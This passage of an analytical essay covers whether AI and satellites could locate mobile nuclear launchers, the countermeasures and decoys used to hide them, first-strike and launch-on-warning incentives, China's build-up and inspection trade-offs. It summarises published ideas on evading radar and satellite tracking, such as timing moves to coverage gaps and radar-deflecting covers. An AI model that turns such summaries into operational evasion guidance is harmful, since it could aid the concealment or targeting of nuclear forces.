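A heavy launcher has to stay on or near roads, which reduces the area an attacker must search. At the Chinese average that Li used, 0.17 kilometres of road per square kilometre, the smaller circle contains about 120 kilometres of road and the larger one about 1,900. Li also assumed that a 100-kiloton warhead would destroy a launcher up to 2.875 kilometres away, so one warhead covers 5.75 kilometres of road. An attacker would therefore need about 21 warheads after 15 minutes and about 330 after an hour. If the roads were so dense that the launcher could be anywhere in the circle, Li's method would give about 43 and 680 warheads.

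Knowing which road the launcher took helps even more. If it was heading north through a valley with no turnings, it can be no more than 15 kilometres up that road after 15 minutes, and three warheads would cover the whole stretch.

Li concluded that moving would not protect a small force of launchers if the United States already knew where they were. A missile from a submarine 4,000 kilometres away would arrive in about 14 minutes. Destroying a launcher moving at 40 km/h would take 8 to 16 warheads, and destroying one moving at 90 km/h, which Li considered technically challenging, would take up to 80. At the higher speed, destroying all 20 launchers in Li's example would take up to 1,600 warheads, and the United States had 1,632 of the relevant type on its submarines at the time. China has since built many more roads and launchers, so the same attack would now take more warheads.

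Any delay in firing also gives the launcher more time to move. According to a 1988 analysis cited by Long and Green, the US Air Force could give ten of its land-based missiles new targets in just under 12 minutes. If the flight took another half an hour, a launcher moving at 60 km/h could be 42 kilometres away when the warheads arrived. By Li's method, the attacker would need about 160 warheads to cover the roads the launcher might be on.

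### From a sighting to a track

An attacker needs to know where every launcher is at the time of the attack, as it would with a fleet of submarines. A research proposal in the Stanton Foundation's *Stanton 2021 Nuclear Security Grant Program* (2021) argues that analysts have underestimated this task by considering a single sensor and a single target. Many launchers will be under cover when a government decides whether to attack. The attacker must therefore have followed each of them to its hiding place, possibly over days or weeks, at night and in bad weather.

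Even a very reliable network would soon lose some of them. If it has a 99% chance of keeping hold of each launcher from one hour to the next, independently of the others, the chance that it never loses any of 20 launchers over a full day is

0.99^(20 × 24) = 0.99^480 ≈ 0.8%

The network could find some of the lost launchers again, so its real chances are better than this. But it would have to find all of them before the attack.

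The owner also chooses when its launchers move. Satellite orbits are predictable, so crews can drive when no satellite is overhead and hide the rest of the time. In three gaps of 20 minutes, a launcher moving at 60 km/h can travel 60 km, which again leaves the attacker about 11,000 square kilometres to search. An attacker that sees an empty road can rule out that route for the time being. The proposal still tentatively concluded that regular gaps of tens of minutes would let launchers escape and stay lost for as long as they could hide.

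### What satellites can see

Ordinary satellite cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, estimate that both conditions hold about 30% of the time over land. Using 2021 weather records for four American submarine and bomber bases, they found that a satellite network could have photographed all four at once in only 64 of the year's 8,760 hours.

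AI can recognise a launcher only if the image contains enough detail. The American company Planet photographs the whole Earth every day with more than 150 small satellites, at a resolution of 4 metres. A DF-31 launcher would be four or five pixels long and less than one pixel wide in such an image, too few pixels to tell it from a lorry. Planet's sharper satellites have a resolution of half a metre and would show it about 36 pixels long and 5 wide. But Planet had only 21 of these in 2024, and they passed over a given place about six times a day. In the four hours between passes, a launcher could drive 240 kilometres at 60 km/h. Planet intends to increase this to as many as 30 passes a day.

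Most schemes for tracking launchers depend on radar because it works at night and through cloud. A radar satellite can build up a detailed picture of stationary objects and detect moving vehicles, whose motion slightly changes the frequency of the waves they reflect. Li examined a planned American network of 21 satellites and found several ways to evade its moving-target mode.

This mode detects only movement towards or away from the satellite. A launcher driving at 20 km/h across the radar's line of sight could disappear for 36 to 100 seconds. It would travel only a few hundred metres in that time, but at a busy junction it might be impossible to identify among the reappearing vehicles. Buildings and trees also block the radar when the satellite is low in the sky. By Li's rough estimate, three-storey buildings would hide a launcher for about three-quarters of a satellite's pass, and rows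 of trees for almost all of it.

Li also proposed covering the launcher with a box whose flat, slightly tilted sides would reflect radar away from the satellite. In theory, the box could weaken the reflection by a factor of 1,000, and the United States would then need 2,139 satellites to get the coverage it expected from 21. If the box weakened the reflection by a factor of only 50, the United States would need 200.

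Two hundred radar satellites would have been extremely expensive when Li was writing. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office estimated that each additional large one would cost about $1 billion, according to Fetter and Sankaran. *Hide and Seek*, Thomas MacDonald's 2021 doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, simulated several satellite networks and the attacks they would make possible. In its simulations, tracking launchers took 50 or more satellites, at a total cost of a few hundred billion dollars. MacDonald found that the launchers' owner could defeat such a network with countermeasures that were cheap or already available.

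Radar satellites can now be much smaller and cheaper. The Finnish company ICEYE builds 85-kilogram ones for $5 million to $10 million each. But by Fetter and Sankaran's estimate, a small radar satellite covers only about a hundredth as much ground as one of the large satellites in the 2007 study. It would take about a hundred small satellites to match one large one, and they would cost $500 million to $1 billion before launch, so the saving is modest at best. Their main advantage is that they pass over the same road much more often, which shortens the gaps in coverage that launchers rely on. Fetter and Sankaran think that hundreds or thousands of them could watch the Earth's surface persistently.

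Fetter and Sankaran used a count of 18 ICEYE satellites, and the company has launched more since. ICEYE's *Beyond Golden Dome* (2025) promotes commercial satellites as a way to watch for signs of an upcoming missile launch. China launched more than 400 satellites in about two years up to 2024, as part of an effort to use satellites for surveillance and targeting. American forces now have to hide mobile launchers too. Wermeling (2026), in *Countering Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance in the Pacific*, writes that the survival of the US Army's and Marine Corps' launchers is in question.

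MacDonald's price estimate may therefore become outdated sooner than the finding about countermeasures. In a later talk, *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (2023), MacDonald argued that crews can already keep launchers safe by changing how they operate, and that earlier studies had assumed crews would operate the launchers badly. Technical countermeasures, some already in use, should continue to protect the launchers in the near future.

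### The case against relying on mobility

In the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a 2017 summary of their article *The New Era of Counterforce*, the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that technology is undermining the main ways of protecting nuclear weapons. Reinforced shelters have lost much of their value because missiles are more accurate. A warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a reinforced missile silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance in 2017. Better sensors are also making weapons harder to hide. Large arsenals offered some protection too, but governments have cut theirs since the Cold War.

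The accuracy figures say more about silos than about launchers. A warhead can destroy a launcher from nearly 3 kilometres away, so the attacker's main problem is finding it. Lieber and Press acknowledge that this "remains a major challenge". They support their claim that it is getting easier with a detailed analysis of how well sensors could cover North Korea's roads. But Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, points to a footnote in which they admit that the results do not apply directly to much larger countries such as Russia and China. China has about 80 times North Korea's area. Ludvik still accepts that the trend is against the hider. Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas challenged the article in *Correspondence* (2018), an exchange with Lieber and Press subtitled *New Era or New Error?*

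Long and Green support the pessimists with evidence from the Cold War. In 1985 the US government ordered an urgent programme to make Soviet mobile missiles vulnerable. According to a declassified history by the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, the aim was to be able to destroy at least 50 to 75% of them. Satellites could locate a radio transmission, though probably only to within several kilometres. The content of the messages could be more useful, because once analysts had learned which clearing a code name referred to, any crew that reported from there gave away its position. Long and Green also quote a Russian officer who wrote, citing the Western press, that intercepted signals had revealed where the Soviet Union's rail-mobile missiles were.

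How well the programme worked is still secret, and censors removed two pages about it from the agency's history. Even if the programme had met its target, a quarter to a half of the missiles could have survived. It might have reduced the damage from Soviet retaliation but would not have prevented it.

In the 1991 Gulf War, the United States flew about 1,500 sorties against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers without one confirmed kill. Sceptics often cite this record, but Long and Green consider it a poor guide to a nuclear attack. American analysts had not studied the Scuds' deployment sites beforehand, and pilots with conventional bombs had to find the exact vehicle. The Iraqis also sent orders by landline and courier, leaving few radio signals to intercept.

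Iraq's precautions also show that a force can stay off the radio if its commanders accept slower orders and less freedom to move. Radio silence is harder for a nuclear force, because an attack might cut its communication lines before the order to retaliate got through. The government could let crews decide when to fire, but that would raise the risk of an unauthorised launch.

Long and Green also criticise Li for considering only radar satellites. The United States has stealth drones, ground sensors small enough to pass for rocks, and tracking devices that an agent might attach to a vehicle. It can also locate a transmitter within moments by combining intercepts from the ground, aircraft and satellites. The RQ-170 stealth drone flew over Iran and Pakistan undetected, although one crashed in Iran in 2011. Russian and Chinese air defences would be much more dangerous for it.

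In *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles*, Bracken (2020) expects AI to succeed through no single breakthrough, but by combining many sources such as drone video, phone locations, security cameras, hacked computers and reports from insiders. This relies on inference as much as detection, as did Le Monde's use of fitness data to date a French submarine's patrol. Even if a net hides the launcher, a phone carried by a driver in the convoy could reveal its location. AI has become far more capable since 2020, which makes Bracken's argument more serious than one based on satellites alone. But strict rules for crews could remove many of these clues, and there is no public evidence that anyone can track a whole missile force this way.

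### AI for the hider

Edward Geist of RAND thinks AI could help the hider more than the finder. *Military Deception* (Geist and Blumenthal 2019) points out that the hider has accurate data about its own launchers, while the finder has only what its sensors pick up, some of which may be false. The hider can use its data to train software that imitates a real launcher's signals. One method trains two programs against each other, with one producing fakes and the other trying to spot them, and both improve with practice. Developers have used this method to create convincing photographs of people who don't exist.

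Geist's "fog of war machine" would plan the whole deception, including where to put decoys and what false radio messages to send. It could also add odd features to real launchers' signals, so that an adversary searching for launchers could no longer be sure what a real one looked like.

Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) draws on computer science to argue that the computing needed to reconcile each new sensor reading with all the others can grow faster than the computing available (explained in Lin's 2025 review, *More Data Is Not the Answer*). For example, if ten similar lorries drive out of view and ten reappear, there are 10!, or about 3.6 million, ways to match them up. A computer can quickly find the best match between two snapshots, but no known method is always fast for three or more.

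Lin argues that the finder might still succeed, because the argument is about the worst possible case and actual searches may be easier. Lin adds that an approximate answer may be good enough. Geist and Blumenthal reply that deception software could exploit the shortcuts used to produce such answers.

The argument about data is stronger than the one about computing. If the lorries look identical and no sensor recorded them between sightings, many ways of matching them fit the evidence equally well, and a faster computer can't determine which is right.

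RAND's January 2026 report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* also predicts that AI will strengthen hiding. Geist co-wrote it with Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues, so it isn't independent support for his view. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, the report describes AI that would direct swarms of decoys, time movements to gaps in satellite coverage, and sometimes reveal real forces on purpose if that added to the confusion. The report says AI will process satellite images, radar returns and intercepts faster than any human analyst, but argues that even a superintelligent AI couldn't analyse information it didn't have.

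Geist's argument depends on the finder having few verified examples of real launchers, which may be hard to arrange for missiles that have appeared in parades and exercises for years. RAND's argument depends on armed forces buying large numbers of cheap autonomous decoys and taking deception seriously, which they have often failed to do. RAND's report is also about warfare in general. A few hours of confusion may be enough in a conventional battle, whereas nuclear launchers may have to stay hidden for months.

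The hider has an advantage in testing, though. It can try its decoys against its own sensors, as Lin notes, but the attacker can't try its software against decoys it has never seen. Fetter and Sankaran add that a country may not use all its countermeasures in peacetime exercises. The attacker might not find out whether its software works until it attacks.

Geist and Blumenthal predict that better deception will create a more "jittery" world rather than make governments feel safer. Each side would know that the other may be hiding something and couldn't fully trust even honest attempts at openness.

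### Ten launchers and 990 decoys

Suppose an AI system flags 90% of real launchers and, by mistake, 10% of decoys. An owner has 10 real launchers and 990 decoys:

10 × 0.9 = 9 real launchers flagged

990 × 0.1 = 99 decoys flagged

Only 9 of the 108 flagged objects are real launchers, so the system's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is about 8%. Its recall, the share of real launchers it finds, is 90%. An attacker with 1,000 warheads could hit all 108 objects several times, but the tenth launcher would survive because the system never flagged it. An attacker with 100 warheads would run out before hitting every flagged object.

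Decoys have to look right to every sensor the attacker uses. An inflatable launcher may fool a camera but give off no engine heat and reflect radar differently from steel. Suppose the attacker has several kinds of sensor, each with the same 90% and 10% rates, and flags anything that most of them identify as a launcher. If their errors are independent, the results improve quickly:

| Number of sensors | Real launchers flagged, on average | Decoys flagged, on average | Chance of flagging all ten launchers |
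|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 99 | 35% |
| 3 | 9.7 | 28 | 75% |
| 5 | 9.9 | 8 | 92% |

If five sensors made independent errors, the attacker would have only about 18 targets and would probably have flagged every launcher, so cheap decoys would be almost useless. But the errors are unlikely to be independent. A tunnel hides a launcher from cameras, heat sensors and radar, and a decoy built on a real chassis, with a running engine and a dummy missile, could fool all three. Li thought China might already have vehicles carrying dummy missiles for training. Extra sensors therefore help most against poor decoys and much less against good decoys or hiding places.

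Each sensor may also become more accurate. If a single system flagged 99% of real launchers and only 1% of decoys, it would flag about ten of each. The owner would need 9,900 decoys to get back to 99 false alarms. Even if each decoy cost only 1% as much as a launcher, 9,900 of them would cost as much as 99 launchers, and the owner might do better to buy more launchers. False radio signals are better value. Fetter and Sankaran think it would be fairly simple and cheap to deploy hundreds of decoy transmitters for every real one and use generative AI to produce the messages.

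A country can also make its launchers look like something common. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile whose launcher looked identical to an ordinary articulated lorry. Fetter and Sankaran say that even the sharpest satellite images could not have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of ordinary lorries on Soviet roads. If there were 200,000 such lorries and a program wrongly flagged one in a thousand, it would produce 200 false targets at no cost to the launcher's owner. But an unusual escort, an intercepted message or an insider could reveal the launcher. The disguise also gives an attacker a reason to target civilian lorries, and it would make launchers harder to count under an arms treaty.

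A launcher in its garrison gets little benefit from gaps in satellite coverage or a national road network, because the attacker already knows where it is, and watching a few gates is much easier than following vehicles across a continent. Fetter and Sankaran warn that a government that expects war and sees launchers preparing to leave may be tempted to strike before they disperse. The owner can reduce this danger by always keeping some launchers away from their bases, or by relocating them in peacetime, as Li suggested. Waiting for a crisis to disperse them is riskier. Bracken writes that no country has ever dispersed all its mobile missiles from their peacetime locations, and that doing so could provoke the attack it was meant to survive.

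## How nuclear states react when they fear being found

A government that believes a rival can find its launchers and submarines will act on that belief, even if the belief is false. It may build more weapons, prepare to fire them sooner or, in the worst case, attack first.

### Fear of the other side's fear

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on nuclear strategy at RAND, asked whether two rational opponents who both want to avoid a fight could still start one out of fear of each other. He used the example of a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave. But the burglar may suspect that the householder is about to shoot, and the householder may suspect that the burglar suspects it, which gives each a reason to fire first. Schelling wanted to know whether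 such fears could compound, through what he called a "multiplier" effect, until a small initial chance of attack became a large one.

How nuclear states react when they fear their forces could be found depends largely on how much either side would gain by striking first. If the other side could retaliate just as well after being hit, there would be little reason to rush an attack.

### When attacking first looks cheaper

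Suppose that being struck first costs a country 100, in whatever units its government uses to measure a disaster. If the country strikes first instead, only the rival's surviving weapons can hit back. If a share *s* of them survives, retaliation costs 100 × *s*. The government also thinks that, if it waits, the rival will attack with probability *q*. Its expected costs are:

waiting: 100 × *q*

striking first: 100 × *s*

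Striking first looks less harmful than waiting whenever *q*, the probability that the rival is about to attack, is greater than *s*, the share of the rival's force that would survive the strike. If 90% would survive, the government would have to be more than 90% sure that an attack was coming, but if only 10% would survive, it would have to be just over 10% sure. Better detection makes *s* smaller, so a weaker suspicion can justify an attack.

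The model probably errs in assuming that damage falls in proportion to the number of weapons destroyed. Sixty warheads aimed at the largest cities would do far more than a tenth of the damage of 600. If they did 70% of it, a government that struck first would still suffer damage of 70, so it would need to be more than 70% sure of being attacked before striking. The model also gives a government only two choices, when it could negotiate or wait for better information, and counts retaliation as the only harm from starting a nuclear war. These three simplifications make striking first look more attractive than it is. The model makes waiting look too attractive in one respect, since it leaves out the harm that Wohlstetter argued waiting can do to a government that expects to lose a conventional war.

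The model also treats *q* as fixed, although the rival's likelihood of attacking depends on its own fear. A small extension shows how Schelling's multiplier could work. Suppose each leader's reluctance to start a nuclear war adds between 0 and 100 to the loss from striking first, with every value equally likely. The chance that a frightened leader strikes is then *q* − *s*, or zero if *q* is smaller than *s*. Suppose each side also has a 20% chance of attacking regardless, perhaps because of a mistaken order.

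If *s* is 0.1 for both countries, each begins by fearing a 20% chance of attack. But each knows that the other has the same fear and may act on it, which raises the chance:

20% + 80% × (20% − 10%) = 28%

Now each side fears a 28% chance of attack, so the same calculation gives 34%, and the figure keeps rising until it settles at 60%. If *s* is 0.2 or more, the process never starts and the chance of attack stays at 20%. The numbers are invented, but they show why forces that can survive an attack are so valuable: they keep each side's fear from increasing the other's.

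The spiral occurs only if both sides' weapons are exposed. If only one country's weapons are exposed, that country gains little by striking first, because most of its rival's weapons would survive. It will be more tempted to fire as soon as it thinks an attack has begun.

### When the belief is wrong

No government can measure *s* before a war, so it has to act on an estimate. Suppose a new tracking system would let an attacker destroy only 10% of a rival's weapons, but the attacker believes the figure is 90%. It may strike on a 10% suspicion that the rival will attack, and then suffer nearly full retaliation. If the rival wrongly thinks that the system works, it will expect an attack and may prepare to fire early.

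Geist and Lohn (2018) concluded in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* that an AI system for tracking a rival's nuclear launchers "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing", and that one that nearly worked might be more dangerous than one that did. They drew on three RAND workshops held in 2017, where nuclear and AI specialists tried to look ahead to 2040. One group, mostly nuclear specialists, thought AI could track a rival's launchers. Another, which included an expert on software that generates fakes, thought the launchers' owners could fool it.

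One reason is timing. RAND calculated that an attacker would need three large submarine-launched warheads, arriving after a ten-minute flight, to be confident of destroying one launcher. One or two nuclear cruise missiles fired from close range could do the same, but the attacker would have only minutes to use them and would feel pressure to act. A country that saw such missiles arrive near its borders might decide to use its own weapons before it lost them.

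Geist and Lohn cite Russia as a government that reacted to the fear of being found. Around 2000, Russia planned to scrap its large silo-based missiles and rely on mobile launchers. It later returned to large missiles with the Sarmat, which carries several warheads and sits in a silo that would probably not survive an attack by itself. Geist and Lohn inferred that Russian leaders had become worried about their mobile launchers and now intended to fire during an attack instead of waiting it out. If their inference was right, fear changed Russia's plans even though nobody had shown that the United States could track the launchers.

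### Weapons that can wait

In *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960), Schelling discussed how a false alarm or an act of mischief could set off a nuclear war. Air Force Magazine introduced the article with a call for forces that do not have to go off "like a match in a fireworks factory". A country's response to feared exposure makes war less likely if it lets the government wait and find out whether an alarm is real.

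Adding warheads can pass this test if enough of them would survive. In *The strategy of conflict* (first published in 1960), Schelling (1980) pointed out that concern about surprise attack can reverse the usual argument for limiting missiles. Suppose each missile has an even chance of destroying one enemy missile, and each country needs ten survivors to retaliate effectively. If both countries have 200 missiles and one fires all of them, the other has about 100 left. If both have 20, the other has about ten left, which is barely enough.

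But extra weapons may also threaten the rival. A silo-based missile with ten warheads can attack several targets, and an enemy might destroy all ten with only two of its own. Such missiles are therefore useful for a first strike and tempting targets for one. A country that buys them to feel safer may give its rival a reason to do the same.

More submarines give a state more weapons that it doesn't have to fire quickly, as long as they stay hidden. Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, warns that submarines are "fail-deadly", meaning they can go from the safest part of an arsenal to the most vulnerable without their owner noticing, as the Soviet Union's experience in the Cold War suggests. Press recommends mixing mobile weapons with weapons in hardened shelters. An attacker then has to solve several different problems, and a long hunt for the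 mobile weapons may warn the crews of the sheltered ones. A government with a mixed force can also take an ambiguous alarm less seriously.

Dispersing launchers or bombers in a crisis protects them but may alarm a rival. Press thinks the option is still worth having, partly because it lets a government show that it is worried without firing anything. Dispersal also brings a risk of accidents. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, pointed out on the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026 that launchers are more likely to have an accident when they drive faster to evade an attack.

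### Firing before the warheads land

Launch on warning means firing missiles after sensors detect an attack but before the incoming warheads arrive. It can protect missiles in silos whose locations are known, because the warheads would hit empty silos. In the model, it raises *s* without adding weapons, but the government can no longer wait to see whether the attack is real.

In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false and reported a malfunction. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, fears that a country that trusted AI completely might remove officers like Petrov, or that such officers might stop questioning the machine.

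An alarm is also more convincing when a government already expects an attack. Suppose a warning system never misses a real attack and gives one false alarm every 10,000 hours, or about once in 14 months. In calm times, the chance of an attack in any given hour might be one in ten million, so an alarm is about 1,000 times more likely to be false than real. In a severe crisis, the chance might be one in a thousand. The probability that the same alarm is real is then

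0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.0001) ≈ 91%

A government that fires in those circumstances has good reason to believe the alarm but will still be wrong about one time in eleven. Fear of exposure therefore increases the danger both by encouraging countries to adopt launch on warning and by making false alarms more believable.

AI could reduce this danger if it recognised real launches sooner or caught more errors, which would give leaders longer to think. But no country has records of a large nuclear attack on which to train such a system. As Horowitz notes, developers would have to rely on simulations, and nobody could be sure how the system would handle something the simulations had missed.

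Some governments also worry that an attack will kill their leaders or cut off their orders. They can respond by authorising other people to launch. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. The commander doesn't have to launch before an incoming warhead lands, so there is time to check. The Soviet Union went further with a system called Perimetr. Accounts of it differ, but Geist and Lohn report that Soviet leaders considered fully automatic retaliation and chose a version that passed authority to officers if contact with the leadership failed.

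Delegating launch authority makes an attack on a capital or its communications less useful, but it gives more people the power to start a war. If each of 20 commanders has a one-in-10,000 chance a year of launching without good cause, the chance that at least one will is about one in 500 a year. Replacing the commanders with software would remove the risk of a disobedient officer, but also the chance that someone like Petrov would refuse. Britain, France, China and the United States have said they will not hand key nuclear decisions to AI. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* notes that governments have not agreed what keeping a "human in the loop" means or how to hold each other to it.

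### China's build-up

China has expanded its arsenal, its submarine fleet and its ability to fire quickly, which makes it the best current test of whether fear of exposure drives these choices. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China has about 620 warheads, while the Pentagon's 2020 estimate was in the low 200s. China is also developing three large fields of missile silos and building more missile submarines.

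According to Breaking Defense (2025), the Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. The Pentagon also thinks China has probably loaded more than 100 silos with missiles intended for an "early warning counterstrike", which The Tribune describes as similar in concept to launch on warning. The Heritage Foundation (2026) says that in December 2024 China fired several long-range missiles in quick succession, as such a counterstrike would require.

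Erickson (2025), summarising the same Pentagon report, says that China can detect a long-range missile in 90 seconds and raise the alert in three to four minutes. If the missile took half an hour to arrive, China's leaders would have roughly 25 minutes to decide and fire. Pimpale points out that a submarine could fire a missile on a low path that covers 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes, which would leave them about five minutes to do the same.

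China may not be able to respond this quickly yet. Kristensen and colleagues believe that it keeps nearly all its warheads apart from its launchers, and it can't retaliate within minutes with a missile whose warhead is in a depot. They also doubt that Xi Jinping, who has purged leaders of the missile force, would normally let the military hold the warheads. But they can match the Pentagon's warhead total only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos, though China may have made those warheads for missiles it is still deploying.

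Fear of a disarming attack would explain China's early-warning satellites, its submarines and many of its silos. Geist and Lohn wrote in 2018 that China appeared to believe the United States was trying to use AI to threaten its nuclear forces. But fear doesn't easily explain the timing of the build-up. Press notes that China accepted a vulnerable arsenal for years and began to build a more secure one as it became more powerful and more active abroad. Fear also doesn't explain China's apparent interest in warheads with yields below 10 kilotons, which would do little to help its forces survive. In another post on the Pentagon's report, Erickson (2025) describes the build-up as a way to gain more options at different stages of a conflict.

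Some American officials have a third explanation, that China wants to match or surpass the United States. Kristensen and colleagues find no evidence that it will. Even the Pentagon's highest projection, 1,500 warheads by 2035, would be less than half the current American stockpile, and the Pentagon no longer repeats that figure. Earlier forecasts also give reason for caution. In 1984 the US Defense Intelligence Agency thought China might have more than 800 warheads by 1994.

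Fear of a first strike is probably one cause of China's nuclear build-up, but the public evidence doesn't show how much of that fear concerns AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that warhead production had slowed while work on counterstrike capabilities continued. This is consistent with China fearing that it could lose its weapons before it can use them, but also with it simply wanting a more modern force. American planners see the same silos in either case, and may treat them as a threat even if China built them for protection.

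### Which governments would automate?

Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, argues that governments confident in their second-strike forces are less likely to use AI in dangerous ways. A faster or more automatic launch system would bring them little benefit, and an accident could do them great harm. More vulnerable nuclear powers, such as North Korea and perhaps Pakistan, may be more willing to take the risk. Russia's work on Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-armed torpedo, fits this pattern because Russia relies heavily on nuclear weapons to make up for weaker conventional forces.

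The danger also depends on how well users understand the technology. Horowitz expects them to trust a new system too much at first, then too little after it disappoints them, and to judge it accurately only with experience. The first stage is the most dangerous, because a government might believe that AI had given it a surveillance advantage and take more risks in a crisis. But distrust can also be harmful if a military rejects software that would have caught a false alarm.

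Horowitz acknowledges there isn't yet enough evidence to test these claims. Russia and North Korea are poor tests because Horowitz also expects autocracies to automate more, since their leaders distrust their own soldiers, and it would be hard to tell which motive was at work. China fits the theory poorly because for decades it kept its warheads in storage, rather than ready to fire at once, even though its arsenal was small and vulnerable. It may have lacked the sensors for anything faster, but its history suggests that both a government's attitude to risk and the vulnerability of its weapons matter.

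### If one country had a very large AI lead

So far the danger has come mainly from what governments believe AI can do. But Pimpale argues that a country with a large enough lead in AI could actually disarm a nuclear rival, because AI would make its defences much cheaper. In Pimpale's example, a nuclear missile costs $1 million and an interceptor that can stop it costs $10 million, so the defender has to spend more than the attacker. If AI took over most of the engineering, the interceptor might cost $100,000, while a rival without such AI still paid $1 million for each missile. The leading country could then afford large networks of satellites and drones to find the rival's weapons, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit to stop the missiles it missed.

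The arithmetic is weaker than the example suggests. Pimpale expects AI to cut military costs by about a factor of ten by the mid-2030s, which would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. Reaching $100,000 would take a hundredfold cut. Pimpale cites the accounts of two rocket companies, where research, development and administration make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending. Even if AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall only by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from cheaper parts and production, which Pimpale also expects but supports with less evidence.

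In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) take seriously the idea that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, could be used to disarm a nuclear state, but they call it "far from obvious". They point out that nuclear weapons use fairly old technology and that an attacker can't hack a bomb that isn't connected to a network. They worry more about what a threatened country would do. It might give more people the authority to launch, or build a system that fires automatically unless someone regularly sends a code to stop it. It could also threaten to cause a nuclear winter by setting off a hidden stockpile on its own territory, which no missile defence could stop.

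Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, think deterrence will probably survive. They stress the physics of detection and the many ways to hide, and add that an attacker can't rehearse. If it tests malware on the networks that carry launch orders, the other side may think the war has started. A president told that AI had located every Chinese weapon would have to risk American cities on a system that had never been used this way, and a single missed submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. The United States also held back when it alone had nuclear weapons, partly because its leaders didn't want to be seen as aggressors.

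Pimpale and these sceptics differ partly over speed. Winter-Levy compares the time it takes to turn AI progress into a military advantage with the time a rival needs to adapt. Satellites and interceptors on the scale Pimpale considers would take years to deploy, and the rival would see them. Better software for analysing existing data could arrive much faster and leave no visible sign, so a rival would have no reason to change its habits until it was too late.

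A rival's ability to protect its forces also depends on its own technology. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* takes a middle position, arguing that nuclear weapons mainly buy time. China has its own AI industry and could use that time to protect its forces, so the United States probably couldn't disarm it. Russia and the smaller nuclear powers might be unable to keep up.

They also disagree about how much retaliation a leader would accept. If an attack destroyed 90% of China's 620 warheads, 62 would remain. Many academic theorists think those 62 would deter an attacker almost as well as the full arsenal. The other view, which Winter-Levy says has long been American policy, is that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, so even an incomplete attack could be worthwhile. In the model, this is a dispute about how quickly damage falls as *s* falls. Pimpale's interceptors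 matter most to people who hold the second view, because they could make a partly successful strike one that a leader might consider.

The sceptics have the stronger case about a complete disarming strike, since every part of an untested plan would have to work the first time. But a country that expects to lose its deterrent in ten years has a reason to act now. Pimpale lists its options, which range from sabotaging the leading country's AI training to bombing data centres. *Against racing to AGI* warns that such a preventive war is most plausible when the leading country can't credibly promise not to use its AI to dominate others. The war could then begin years before anyone could carry out a disarming strike.

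## Arms inspections that also reveal targets

Governments that fear each other's weapons can agree to limit them instead of building more or attacking first. Each then has to check that the other is keeping its word. Inspectors can do this, but an inspector who counts the missiles at a base also learns where they are, how they are guarded and perhaps how to destroy them.

This problem helped to prevent a complete ban on nuclear tests. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted on-site inspections, but every visit was also an opportunity to spy. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, as Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative*. Later that year the two governments banned tests everywhere except underground.

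### How much an inspector can safely see

The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016. Two rivals who both cut back could keep the same balance for less money, so it is odd that they rarely agree to. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that a country could remove this fear by letting its rival look everywhere, and they build a model to explain why countries refuse.

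The model has two countries, a builder that could arm in secret and a monitor that wants to stop it. The monitor offers terms for settling their disputes. The builder decides whether to allow inspections and whether to arm anyway. The monitor can attack or start an arms race at any time. Inspections make the monitor more likely to catch the builder cheating, but they may also improve the monitor's chances in a war.

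A deal works only if the chance of detection is high enough to deter the builder from cheating, but not so high that the monitor learns enough to prefer attacking. The full model repeats indefinitely and includes the cost of arming and its chance of success, but a single round with invented numbers shows the logic.

Let *t* be the chance that the monitor catches cheating in time. The builder gains 40 if it cheats successfully and loses 10 if the monitor catches it. It will keep to the deal if

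10 × *t* ≥ 40 × (1 − *t*), so *t* ≥ 80%

The deal is worth 30 to the monitor. An attack is worth 12 if the monitor has learned nothing, and 12 + 20 × *t* if it has learned about the builder's bases from inspections. The monitor will keep to the deal if

12 + 20 × *t* ≤ 30, so *t* ≤ 90%

Inspections that catch between 80% and 90% of cheating would therefore satisfy both countries. Now suppose the missiles stand next to radars and command posts, so that the same inspections reveal more. An attack is then worth 12 + 30 × *t*, and the monitor will keep to the deal only if *t* is 60% or less. Deterring the builder still requires at least an 80% chance of detection, so no level of inspection works. At 70%, for example, the builder would cheat and the monitor would attack.

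If inspections revealed nothing useful to an attacker, some level of inspection would work however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect detection, a state that cheated would be no better off than if it had armed openly without a deal. An inspection method that reveals less can therefore be as useful as one that detects more.

### Palaces, battleships and a factory gate

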